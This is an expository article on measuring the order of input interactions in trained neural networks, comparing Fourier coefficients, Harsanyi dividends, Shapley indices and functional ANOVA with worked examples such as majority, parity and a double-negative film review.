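# Measuring High-Order Interactions in Trained Neural Networks

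## What is an interaction, and what is its order?

A trained neural network takes inputs and produces an output, such as a score, a label or a next word. Sometimes the output is close to the sum of separate contributions from each input. Often it is not, because the effect of one input depends on the others. An interaction is a joint effect of several inputs that is not the sum of the effects of smaller groups of them. Its order is the number of inputs involved, so a joint effect of two words has order 2. By extension, the separate effect of a single input has order 1.

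The idea is older than neural networks. Statisticians use it to split the variance of a quantity among groups of variables, and game theorists use it to split a payoff among coalitions of players. People who study networks borrow both techniques to work out which inputs drove a particular output, and to ask how much testing can establish about what a model does. Order matters for testing because someone who changes one input at a time will detect effects of order 1 but may miss an effect that appears only when ten inputs take particular values together.

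### A double negative

Take the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, gave it to BERT, an early language model, in a version fine-tuned to rate reviews. The score came out at +0.98, strongly favourable. When they hid the word "never", it dropped to −0.96. "Never" is a negative word, and taking it away made the review worse. In their breakdown of the score, "never" and "fails" each count against the review on their own and count heavily in its favour as a pair. (The breakdown uses Harsanyi dividends, which credit a set of words with whatever its subsets leave unexplained.)

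Many popular explanation methods give each word one score and cannot separately record the joint effect of a pair. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the same sentence in *SPEX* and note that such methods assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". These methods divide the pair's positive effect between the two words, and if that effect is large enough, it outweighs the negative effect each word has alone. The scores then wrongly suggest that "fails" is positive by itself.

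An idealised version, with invented scores of +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, shows the arithmetic. With both words present the score is +1. With only "never" or only "fails" it is −1. With neither, what remains is roughly "her acting … to impress", and the score is +1 again. If the effects simply added, then starting from neither word, each would lower the score by 2 and the two together would lower it by 4, to −3. The actual score is +1, so the sum of separate effects is off by 4:

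f(both) − f(only "never") − f(only "fails") + f(neither) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

This difference of differences is zero whenever two effects add, and it is the simplest test for an interaction. Let x₁ = +1 if "never" is present and −1 if it is hidden, and define x₂ the same way for "fails". Each of the four scores then equals the product x₁x₂, so an ideal double negative is a pure interaction of order 2, with no order-1 terms.

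### The Fourier expansion

Every function of two-valued inputs breaks up into products like this one. O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the theory. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is +1 or −1, and let f(x) be any real number that depends on x. Then there is exactly one way to write

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x)

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S of the inputs. Here χ_S(x) is the parity of S, the product of the inputs in S, which flips sign whenever any one of them flips. For the empty set it is the constant 1. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S, and the number of inputs in S, written |S|, is the order of the term.

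Such an expansion always exists. For any pattern a of +1s and −1s, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when x = a and 0 for every other x. Multiplying each product by f(a) and summing over all patterns therefore gives f(x) for every x. Expanding the brackets leaves a weighted sum of parities, with no input squared, because each input appears in only one factor of each product. The expansion is also unique, because the 2ⁿ parities span the space of all such functions, which has 2ⁿ dimensions, so they must be linearly independent.

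The coefficients come from an average:

f̂(S) = average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs

This works because the product of two different parities is the parity of a non-empty set, and such a parity is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Multiplying f by χ_S and averaging therefore cancels every term except the one for S. When f takes only the values +1 and −1, f̂(S) is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity of S, minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

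For a pair of inputs, the Fourier coefficient is one quarter of the difference of differences from the "never fails" example, averaged over every context, meaning every setting of the remaining inputs. Because of this averaging, a pair that interacts strongly in one context and just as strongly in the opposite direction in another gets a coefficient of zero. The joint effect then appears in a higher-order term that includes inputs from the context.

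Parseval's identity turns the coefficients into a budget:

average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)²

The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, so the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance of f. Each nonempty set of inputs accounts for a definite share of that variance, and the shares don't overlap. Without this property, we couldn't say clearly how much of a function is high-order.

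### Degree, weight and sensitivity

The degree of f is the largest order with a non-zero coefficient. It is simple to define and fragile in practice, since a coefficient of one millionth on a set of forty inputs is enough to give a function degree 40. Measurements on networks lean more on the spectral weight at order k, written Wₖ, which is the sum of squared coefficients over all sets of size k. From the weights comes the mean order, the average order of the non-constant terms when each counts in proportion to its squared coefficient:

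mean order = Σ |S| f̂(S)² / variance of f

*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity the mean dimension, a term from statistics.

The numerator equals the average sensitivity of f, also called its total influence, which can be computed without finding any coefficients. The derivative Dᵢf(x) is half the difference between the output when xᵢ = +1 and the output when xᵢ = −1, with the other inputs held fixed. The average sensitivity is the average of Dᵢf(x)² over all x, summed over i = 1 to n. If the output of f is always +1 or −1, Dᵢf(x)² is 1 when flipping xᵢ changes the output and 0 when it does not, so the average sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone.

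O'Donnell proves that this equals Σ |S| f̂(S)² as follows. Any term that does not contain xᵢ is the same for xᵢ = +1 and xᵢ = −1, so it drops out of Dᵢf, while a term that does contain xᵢ loses that factor. Hence Dᵢf is the sum of f̂(S) times the parity of S without i, over all sets S that contain i. By Parseval's identity, the average of (Dᵢf)² is the sum of f̂(S)² over those same sets. Adding these averages over all inputs i counts each f̂(S)² once for each member of S, or |S| times.

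Mean order is therefore average sensitivity divided by variance, and the division matters. Consider the function of two inputs that is −1 only when both are −1. If −1 stands for "true", this is logical AND, the simplest conjunction. Its expansion is

½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

so it has weight ½ at order 1 and ¼ at order 2, and the remaining ¼ is the squared mean. The average sensitivity is ½ + 2·¼ = 1. The variance is ¾, which makes the mean order 4/3. Multiply the output by ten and the average sensitivity rises a hundredfold while the mean order stays put. For comparing two models whose scores run on different scales, that makes mean order the safer number.

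Functions can have the same mean order even when their variance is distributed very differently across orders. For example, a function with 99% of its variance at order 1 and 1% at order 51 has a mean order of 1.5, and so does a function with half its variance at order 1 and half at order 2.

### Majority and parity of three bits

Two small functions illustrate what these numbers measure. The majority function returns whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often among x₁, x₂ and x₃. The parity function returns the product x₁x₂x₃. The eight possible inputs fall into four groups.

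| Number of +1s | Inputs in the group | Majority | Parity | Flips that change the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Start with the coefficient of x₁ in majority. The majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two (the ones where x₁ is outvoted), so the coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. By symmetry x₂ and x₃ get ½ as well. For the set of all three inputs, the table shows that majority and parity agree on two inputs and disagree on six, which gives −½. The pairs get nothing: flipping all three inputs reverses the majority but leaves x₁x₂ unchanged, so agreements and disagreements cancel. The mean is zero for the same reason. Altogether,

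majority(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

The four squared coefficients are ¼ each and add up to 1, as Parseval's identity requires. Three are of order 1 and one is of order 3, so W₁ = ¾ and W₃ = ¼. The mean order is 1·¾ + 3·¼ = 1.5. The last column of the table gives the same mean, because six of the eight inputs each have two flips that change the result, and 6·2/8 = 1.5. O'Donnell (2012), in lecture notes also titled *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives both weights as ½. This is a slip, because it doesn't match the coefficients in the same notes.

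Parity is already a single term, with coefficient 1 on the set of all three inputs, so all of its weight is at order 3. Its mean order is therefore 3, the highest possible for three inputs, and flipping any one input always changes the output.

Majority and parity both have degree 3, so degree does not tell them apart, but they behave very differently when simplified. Removing the order-3 term from majority leaves ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which keeps three quarters of the variance and has the right sign on all eight inputs. Removing the order-3 term from parity leaves nothing. Knowing any two of the three bits allows a decent guess at the majority, but gives no help in guessing the parity.

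### Turning a language or image model into such a function

Language models take text and image models take grids of colours, so researchers use masking to get inputs of +1 and −1. They fix one input, divide it into n parts, and replace some of the parts with a neutral value. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original", keeping words 1, 2, 5 and 6, replacing the other two with a mask token, and running the model on the result. Each part is coded as +1 if kept and −1 if masked, so a six-word sentence has 2⁶ = 64 versions. Recording one number for each version gives a function of the kind that the Fourier expansion covers.

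The order of an interaction depends on what the researcher chooses as the parts. Kang and Butler's team used words for film reviews and whole sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and the same method works on documents or patches of an image. An interaction between two words in the same sentence has order 2 if the parts are words, but order 1 if the parts are sentences, because the two words are then kept or masked together. A statement about the order of a model's interactions therefore means little unless the parts are specified. Butler and colleagues also apply the method to training images and to the attention heads inside a language model, treating these as the parts to switch on and off.

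Researchers also choose which output number to record. For a classifier, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. For generated text, they take the model's original answer to the unmasked input and record how probable that answer remains after masking (the negative log-perplexity). A raw score and a final label can have different orders. For example, the sum ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) has mean order 1. Rounding it to +1 or −1 gives the majority function, which adds an order-3 term and raises the mean order to 1.5, even though the result still depends on the inputs only through their sum.

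Some papers code a kept part as +1 and others as −1. The choice does not affect weights, average sensitivity or mean order, because swapping the two reverses the sign of every odd-order coefficient but leaves all the squared coefficients unchanged.

### One input or all inputs

Masking produces a local function, specific to one sentence or image. A different sentence gives a different function with different coefficients. The 64 versions of "Her acting never fails to impress" contain only words from that review and blanks, so the local function carries no information about what the model would do with other words, such as "always" or "rarely". The coefficients average over all 64 versions equally, so they mainly reflect the masked versions rather than the original sentence. The full sentence is only one of the 64, while 20 have exactly three words left.

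A global measurement instead treats the model as one function over all its possible inputs. Demyanenko and colleagues take this approach, and their general definition of mean order applies to inputs that are not binary. To measure one pixel's influence, they redraw its value, see how much the output changes, and average over images. A realistic new value has to fit the rest of the image, but for real photographs nobody knows the distribution of one pixel given all the others. They therefore feed the network random inputs, with every component independently +1 or −1, and compute the mean order on those. This takes little compute and is well defined, but it measures how the network responds to something like television static, and whether that reflects its behaviour on photographs is an empirical question. They report that the mean order measured this way does track how well networks generalise.

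Local and global results can therefore differ and both be correct. For example, a model could have a simple local function around every review tested and still depend on its inputs in a complicated way across reviews.

### What a network can represent, what a task needs, what a model uses

People discussing high-order interactions often conflate three things: the orders a network can represent, the order its task requires, and the order of the function it computes after training.

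What a network can represent rarely limits the order of its interactions. The simplest artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign. O'Donnell lists both majority and AND among the functions of this form. The AND of n inputs has a non-zero coefficient on every subset, including the set of all n, so a single neuron can already reach degree n. It cannot compute parity, because raising an input pushes a weighted sum in the same direction whatever the other inputs are, while in a parity the direction depends on them. A network with a second layer can compute parity. If it has one hidden neuron for each input pattern, and each fires only on its own pattern, the output layer can combine them into any function. This construction is absurdly large, but it shows that a network with enough units can represent interactions of every order.

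The order a task needs is harder to define, because a task only specifies the output on inputs that actually occur. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) considers all the functions that give the right output on every input that can occur, and identifies those of lowest degree. Suppose the correct label is x₁x₂x₃, which looks like a task of order 3, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data. Then x₁x₂ is always 1, so the function x₃ is always right, and the task needs only order 1 on these data.

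A trained model might compute x₃, x₁x₂x₃, or some mixture of the two, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy on the data, where x₁ and x₂ always agree. The two functions give opposite answers when x₁ and x₂ disagree. Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that training favours low-degree functions, which would select x₃, but neither the architecture nor the data guarantees this.

Demyanenko and colleagues give direct evidence that the task alone does not determine the order. They trained a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer on labels given by the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, and varied only the network's size relative to the training set. The mean order rose to a sharp peak where the network was just large enough to fit its training data exactly, which is also where its error on new data peaked. It then fell slowly to a low value as the network grew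 further. They saw the same pattern in experiments with other kinds of network. Networks that began training from adversarially chosen weights also tended to end with a higher mean order.

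## Why do different measures disagree about the same model?

The mean order that Demyanenko and colleagues tracked comes from the Fourier expansion. Other researchers describe networks with Harsanyi dividends, the Shapley interaction index, or the multi-order interaction. These measures can give very different orders for the same function, even when every calculation is correct. They differ mainly in how they treat the inputs outside the set of interest. Some mask all of them, some average over them, and some fix how many remain unmasked.

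### Harsanyi dividends

Write v(S) for the model's output when only the parts in S remain and the others are masked. The Harsanyi dividend of S is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a pair, this is the difference of differences from the film review, taken with every other part masked. The dividends of all the subsets of S add up to v(S), so d(S) is whatever remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of its smaller subsets. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reads each dividend as an AND relationship: a dividend on three regions of an image adds to the output only when all three regions are visible.

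Let zᵢ be 1 if part i remains and 0 if it is masked. Then v is the sum over all sets S of d(S) times the product of zᵢ for i in S. The Fourier expansion writes the same function in terms of xᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1. The product of the zᵢ in a set is zero unless every part in the set remains, whereas the product of the xᵢ is always +1 or −1.

The conjunction of three bits is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. It equals z₁z₂z₃, so it has a single non-zero dividend, of order 3. Substituting zᵢ = (1 + xᵢ)/2 gives (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8, which has a Fourier coefficient of 1/8 on every subset. Apart from the constant, the expansion has three terms of order 1, three of order 2 and one of order 3, all with equal weight, so their mean order is (3·1 + 3·2 + 1·3)/7 = 12/7, or about 1.7.

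The XOR of three bits is their parity rescaled to 0 and 1. It equals (1 + x₁x₂x₃)/2, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are present, so its only non-constant Fourier term is the parity x₁x₂x₃. Its dividends, however, are nonzero at all three orders. One bit alone gives an output of 1, so each single bit has a dividend of 1. Two bits give 0, so each pair has a dividend of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Three bits give 1, and the dividends of the smaller sets sum to 3·1 − 3·2 = −3, so the set of all three has a dividend of 1 − (−3) = 4.

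| Measure | Conjunction of three bits | XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of each set of size 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −2, 4 |
| Fourier coefficient of each set of size 1, 2, 3 | 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 0, 1/2 |
| Fourier mean order | 12/7 | 3 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 1/2 | 0 |
| Joint effect of a pair, third bit masked / present | 0 / 1 | −2 / 2 |

Judging by dividends, the conjunction is purely third-order and XOR is a mixture. Judging by Fourier coefficients, it's the other way round. The two descriptions do always agree on degree, as the conversion between them shows:

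f̂(S) = Σ d(T) / 2^|T|

d(S) = 2^|S| Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) f̂(T)

Both sums run over all sets T that contain S. If the terms for all larger sets are zero, only the term for S itself remains in each sum, so d(S) and f̂(S) are either both zero or both non-zero.

The factor 2^|S| makes dividends hard to estimate. The dividend of ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent error, the variance of the dividend's error is 1,024 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages its outputs, which shrinks the error. Kang and colleagues say their earlier dividend-based algorithm failed in practice because of this amplification, and SPEX uses the Fourier expansion instead.

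### Masking an input or averaging over it

The functional ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance) extends the Fourier idea to inputs with any values and any distribution. It writes f(x) as a sum of terms f_S(x), one for each set of inputs, with

f_S(x) = average of f with the inputs in S held fixed − Σ f_T(x)

where the sum covers all strictly smaller subsets T of S. The term for the empty set is the overall mean. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that for two-valued inputs with equally likely values, this decomposition is the same as coding the inputs as +1 and −1 and multiplying them. The Fourier expansion is therefore the functional ANOVA of fair coin flips.

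Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, run this recursion with three ways of removing an input: setting it to a fixed baseline, drawing it from its overall distribution, or drawing it from its distribution given the remaining inputs. With a fixed baseline, the ANOVA terms for a particular example are exactly its Harsanyi dividends.

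This explains the disagreement about the conjunction. When the third bit is masked, the output is 0 whatever the other two bits are, so they get no credit. When the third bit is averaged over instead, the output is 1 half the time if the other two are both 1, so they get effects of their own.

The answer also depends on how often each bit is present. Suppose each is present independently with probability p. Writing zᵢ as p + (zᵢ − p) and multiplying out z₁z₂z₃ gives the variance at each order, and the mean order works out as

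3 / (1 + p + p²)

The mean order is 12/7 at p = 1/2, as before, but 1.1 at p = 0.9 and 2.7 at p = 0.1. The same conjunction is therefore almost first-order on data where its conditions usually hold and almost third-order on data where they rarely do. As p approaches 0, the mean order approaches 3, which matches the single dividend, because averaging over bits that are nearly always absent is nearly the same as masking them.

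Measures can also disagree when inputs are correlated. Take f = x₁ + x₂ and suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with mean zero. The expected output is 2x₁ given x₁ and 2x₂ given x₂, so the two separate effects add up to twice the true output. The conditional version of the decomposition therefore needs an interaction term of −2x₁, even though f is a plain sum. Drawing each input independently from its overall distribution avoids this, but it feeds the model combinations that never occur in the data. In a test with correlations of 0.9, Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to a formula that used three of four features. The conditional version gave the unused feature as large an individual effect as the other three.

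### Averaging over contexts

A pair's dividend describes its joint effect against a blank background. To include other backgrounds, let S be a context, meaning a set of other parts that remain unmasked, and define

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, is a weighted sum of these differences over all contexts:

I(i,j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] Δᵢⱼ(S)

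The weights are equivalent to picking a context size from 0 to n − 2 uniformly at random, then a random context of that size. In terms of dividends, I(i,j) is the sum of d(T)/(|T| − 1) over all sets T that contain the pair, so a pair's score includes a share of every larger interaction it belongs to. Each pair in the conjunction therefore scores 1/2, although every pair's dividend is 0. For XOR, each pair scores 0 because its joint effects, −2 without the third bit and +2 with it, average to 0.

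Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, a different team from the one behind *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, split this average by context size:

I^(m)(i,j) = average of Δᵢⱼ(S) over all contexts S with m members

The interaction of order m, written I^(m), is a pair's average interaction over all contexts of m other parts. It makes the other measures of a pair easy to compare. The pair's dividend is I^(0), and its Shapley index is the plain average of I^(m) over m = 0 to n − 2, where n is the number of parts. The Fourier coefficient weights every context equally, so it mainly reflects inputs with about half their parts masked. With 102 parts, and so up to 100 in the context, contexts of 40 to 60 parts carry 96% of the weight in the Fourier average but only 21% in the Shapley average.

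A word's effect can change sign between these backgrounds. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". It scored about 0.81, compared with 0.54 when everything was masked. Adding "but" to the fully masked sentence lowered the score, while adding it last to the otherwise complete sentence raised it. Its Shapley-type average effect over contexts was also positive. The Shapley-type scores for the pairs "bad" and "but", and "but" and "enjoyable", were strongly positive.

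### Context size is not order

The m in I^(m) counts the parts that happen to be present, whether or not they interact with the pair. Writing Δᵢⱼ(S) in terms of dividends makes the difference exact. Every dividend on a set that lacks i or j cancels in the subtraction. A dividend on {i,j} ∪ T, where T is some further set of parts, survives only if all of T is in the context, so

Δᵢⱼ(S) = Σ d({i,j} ∪ T), over all subsets T of S

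To average over contexts of size m, we need the probability that a random choice of m parts out of n − 2 includes all of T. Of the C(n−2, m) possible contexts, C(n−2−|T|, m−|T|) include T, and the ratio simplifies to

C(m, |T|) / C(n−2, |T|)

This is the weight of the term on {i,j} ∪ T in I^(m)(i,j). For a pure pair, T is empty, so the weight is 1 at every m. For a triple, the weight is m/(n − 2), which increases linearly with m. A term that involves all n parts contributes only at m = n − 2.

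A function made entirely of pairwise products therefore has the same I^(m) at every m, including the largest. It has a strong "high-order interaction" in the sense of Zhang and colleagues although its degree is 2, because "high-order" in this literature means "in a large context" rather than "high-degree". The way I^(m) changes with m does give information about order, since I^(m) can change only if the function has terms of order 3 or more.

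The difference affects how researchers interpret their results. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) writes a network's output as a weighted sum of I^(m) over all pairs and all m, with weights proportional to n − 1 − m. It treats the terms with large m as complex reasons for the output. For a purely pairwise function of ten inputs, this formula assigns 22% of the joint effects to contexts of five or more inputs, although no interaction involves more than two inputs.

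The strength of I^(m) can also be lower at middle values of m than at either end, even when the function has no very high-order terms. Suppose every pair has a dividend of 1 and every triple has a dividend of −2/(n − 2). Then I^(m) = 1 − 2m/(n − 2), which is 1 for an empty context, 0 for a half-full one and −1 for a full one. Its absolute value follows much the same U-shaped curve that *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports for many networks, but the function has only degree 3. The same caution applies to the training losses that the paper builds on I^(m).

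Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that I^(m) mixes interactions of different orders, and they define a purified version. For a given m, it averages the dividends of {i,j} ∪ T over all sets T with exactly m members, so it isolates terms of order m + 2. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) uses "order" for the number of variables in a Harsanyi interaction, so readers have to check how each paper defines the term.

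### The neutral value and the output scale

Masking needs a neutral value, but no value is neutral for every model. Kang and colleagues replace words with an "unknown" token and blur patches of an image, while Deng and colleagues replace patches with the average pixel value over many images. Lengerich and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much this choice can matter. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has two separate effects and an interaction. The same function can be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so with a baseline of −1 for both inputs, the separate effects vanish and only the interaction remains.

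The choice of output number, such as a logit or a probability, matters as much. Suppose a model starts from a logit of −4, and each of two words adds 2 to it. There is no interaction on the logit scale. The probabilities are 0.018 with neither word, 0.119 with one and 0.5 with both, so the difference of differences is 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28. This interaction comes entirely from converting logits into probabilities. Units inside a network can also create an interaction from a plain sum. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example of a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

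Researchers often measure effects on the logit because they tend to be closer to additive there, as *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found for cues planted in prompts. This lowers the measured order, and it makes sense for studying how a network combines evidence. Someone worried about how often a model takes a harmful action may care more about the probability, on which the same evidence can have a sharp joint effect.

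Accuracy can also limit interaction scores because it cannot fall below zero. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two language models on text with scrambled word order, with words reduced to their dictionary forms, and with both changes at once. Even before these changes, the models' accuracy on Turkish was so low that it could not fall much further, which limited the interaction scores regardless of how the models processed the text.

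### One variable or two?

The order of an interaction depends on what we treat as the parts, such as words, whole sentences, or a network's internal features. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and let u = x₁x₂. A model that outputs x₁x₂ has an interaction of order 2 in the original inputs but order 1 in u. Changing the variables can also raise the order. A model that outputs x₁ has order 1 in the original inputs but order 2 in u and x₂, because x₁ = ux₂.

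Language models provide real cases. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that approximates a network's internal activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned collection, where each feature contributes along its own fixed direction. If "coffee" and "star" are features, their sum is the same whether a text is about Starbucks or merely mentions coffee and stars. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can solve this by giving Starbucks a feature of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of two and three features to the sum:

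activation ≈ constant + Σ gᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ gᵢgⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ gᵢgⱼgₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here gᵢ is the strength of feature i, the vectors a, b and c are directions in the network's activations, and λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall size of the pair and triple terms. With 16,384 features there are over 130 million pairs, so the pairs share a small number of directions. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the product of the "coffee" and "star" features picks out contexts that refer to Starbucks. PolySAE therefore represents Starbucks as an interaction of order 2, where an ordinary sparse autoencoder would use one variable.

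We can't tell which description is right from how well each one fits the activations. On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE's reconstruction error was 0.55, against 0.52 for the ordinary version in the same setting. There is some evidence that the pair terms capture more than words appearing together, since their strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active at once. GPT-4o-mini rated 12% of a set of 70,000 pairs as a very good match for a combined concept. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts, but by adding the two features' ordinary directions. This shows that those directions are useful, but not whether the model itself computes the product.

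An apparent interaction can also come from a variable left out of the analysis. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives language models four facts, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob carries the peach", and then asks about one of them. Changing the person and changing the relation each shift the internal activations, but the sum of these two shifts differs from the shift caused by changing both together. The difference is between 51% and 59% of the size of the joint shift. The paper traces it to the order in which the text mentions the facts, although it looks like strong evidence that the models combine person and relation.

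In a made-up one-dimensional version, the activation is 0, 1, 2 or 4 for the first, second, third or fourth fact mentioned. If Alice's two facts come first and Bob's follow, with the relations in the same order, the difference of differences is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. Swapping the last two facts changes it to 2 − 4 − 1 + 0 = −3. The activation depends only on the fact's position, yet the difference of differences is nonzero and changes sign, as if person and relation interacted.

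### Which measure suits which question?

Fourier weights measure how much of a model's behaviour a simple approximation can capture. Because the terms are orthogonal, the best approximation of order k is the expansion cut off at order k, and the variance it misses is the total weight of the discarded terms. When realistic inputs matter more than random masks, functional ANOVA can measure the same thing for a chosen input distribution. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) do this in *ORACLE* for networks trained on tabular data. They divide each input's range into bins and fit individual and pairwise effects to the network's outputs. They find that the method works best when each input has a clear meaning, as in an engineering experiment, and less well on internal representations of images and text.

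Harsanyi dividends are better than the Fourier expansion for testing a suspected conjunction. If an auditor thinks that ten particular words together trigger some behaviour, computing the dividend of those ten words takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the model, however long the text is. A pure conjunction of the ten appears as a single full-size dividend. The Fourier expansion spreads the conjunction's weight evenly over 1,023 non-constant terms, which have a mean order of about 5 and include only one term of order 10. The dividend test masks all the other words, so it can miss a trigger that also needs some of them.

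The Shapley approach is useful for explaining a single decision because its scores for individual inputs add up to the difference between the full output and the fully masked one. Its pair scores are a poor guide to interaction order because they include shares of larger interactions. I^(m) directly measures whether the joint effect of two inputs depends on their surroundings.

Another measure, for continuous inputs, is the cross-derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which is a difference of differences for very small changes. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) uses it on numerical inputs and adapts it to the internal features of image models. The cross-derivative suits questions about small changes to a given input, but it can be zero when a conjunction would switch on only after large changes.

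## How can order be measured when there are too many combinations to test?

The measures described so far all involve sums over subsets of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. A text with 20 parts already has about a million masked versions, and Kang and colleagues put the limit of earlier methods for scoring interactions at roughly 20 parts. The main obstacle is running the model, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, computed all 268 million Fourier coefficients for 28 inputs at a rate of 1.6 billion a second. But when Butler and colleagues switched attention heads on and off in a language model, each setting took about 1.7 seconds to evaluate. At that speed, evaluating all 2²⁸ settings of 28 heads would take more than 14 years.

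Setting a maximum order can still leave too many combinations to test. A set of 100 inputs has about 79 million subsets with five members or fewer, and a set of 1,000 has about 8 trillion. Pairs are manageable, since 100 inputs have only 4,950 and an ordinary regression can fit a coefficient to each. Beyond pairs, researchers either estimate a summary of all the terms or search for the few largest.

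### Mean order from single changes

Mean order is average sensitivity divided by variance, and both can be estimated without computing any coefficients. Average sensitivity can be estimated by repeatedly picking a random input pattern, flipping one randomly chosen part, and squaring half the change in output. The estimate is the average of these squares multiplied by n, the number of parts. Suppose the output is always +1 or −1, there are 100 parts, and the true average sensitivity is 2. Then 2% of flips change the output, and 10,000 flips (20,000 model runs) give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.14. The same runs provide an estimate of the variance.

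*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) describes a general version for inputs with more than two values, which redraws an input instead of flipping it. Half the average squared change in output equals the variance of all the terms that include that input. Adding up these variances for every input and dividing by the total variance of the output gives the mean order. One standard design takes about d(N + 2) runs for d inputs and N repetitions, or about 100,000 runs for 100 inputs and 1,000 repetitions.

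They checked their method on a network trained to reproduce the Ishigami function, a standard test formula with three inputs, only two of which interact. That interaction accounts for 24% of the variance, so the true mean order is 1.24. Their estimate for the network was 1.241.

The method needs independent inputs. Take f = x₁ + x₂ again, but suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The output is then +2 or −2, and its variance is 4. Redrawing x₁ alone changes the output by 2 half of the time, so half the mean squared change is ½ · ½ · 4 = 1. The value for x₂ is the same. Dividing their sum by the variance gives an estimated mean order of 2/4 = 0.5, which is impossible because every non-constant term has order at least 1.

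Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not a mean order when inputs are correlated. For images, they use principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels. They add a layer in front of the trained network that converts components back into pixels, and vary one component at a time. The estimate then counts components instead of pixels, and uncorrelated components can still depend on one another. Masking experiments avoid this dependence because the researcher can mask each part independently.

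### Noise stability

Changing many inputs at once can tell apart functions that have the same mean order but distribute their variance differently. Draw x at random, then make a second input y by keeping each xᵢ with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and flipping it otherwise. The number ρ is the correlation between xᵢ and yᵢ. The noise stability of f is

Stab_ρ(f) = average of f(x)·f(y) = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)² = Σ ρᵏ Wₖ

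The formula follows from the Fourier expansion. Each product xᵢyᵢ averages ρ, and the inputs are independent, so the product of the parities of S on x and y averages ρ^|S|. If the two parities are over different sets, their product averages zero. Each sample takes two model runs, however many inputs there are.

Stability at ρ = 0.5 easily distinguishes the two earlier functions with a mean order of 1.5. One has 99% of its variance at order 1 and 1% at order 51, and the other has half at order 1 and half at order 2. If each has mean 0 and variance 1, their stabilities at ρ = 0.5 are 0.495 and 0.375. Close to ρ = 1, their stabilities are nearly equal, because the slope of the stability at ρ = 1 is the average sensitivity, which is the same for both.

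Even a single value of ρ limits how much weight can sit at high orders. Suppose the stability is 1 − δ times the total weight. A term of order T or more contributes at most ρ^T of its weight to the stability, so it loses at least 1 − ρ^T of it. The total loss is δ, so terms of order T or more can hold at most a share

δ / (1 − ρ^T)

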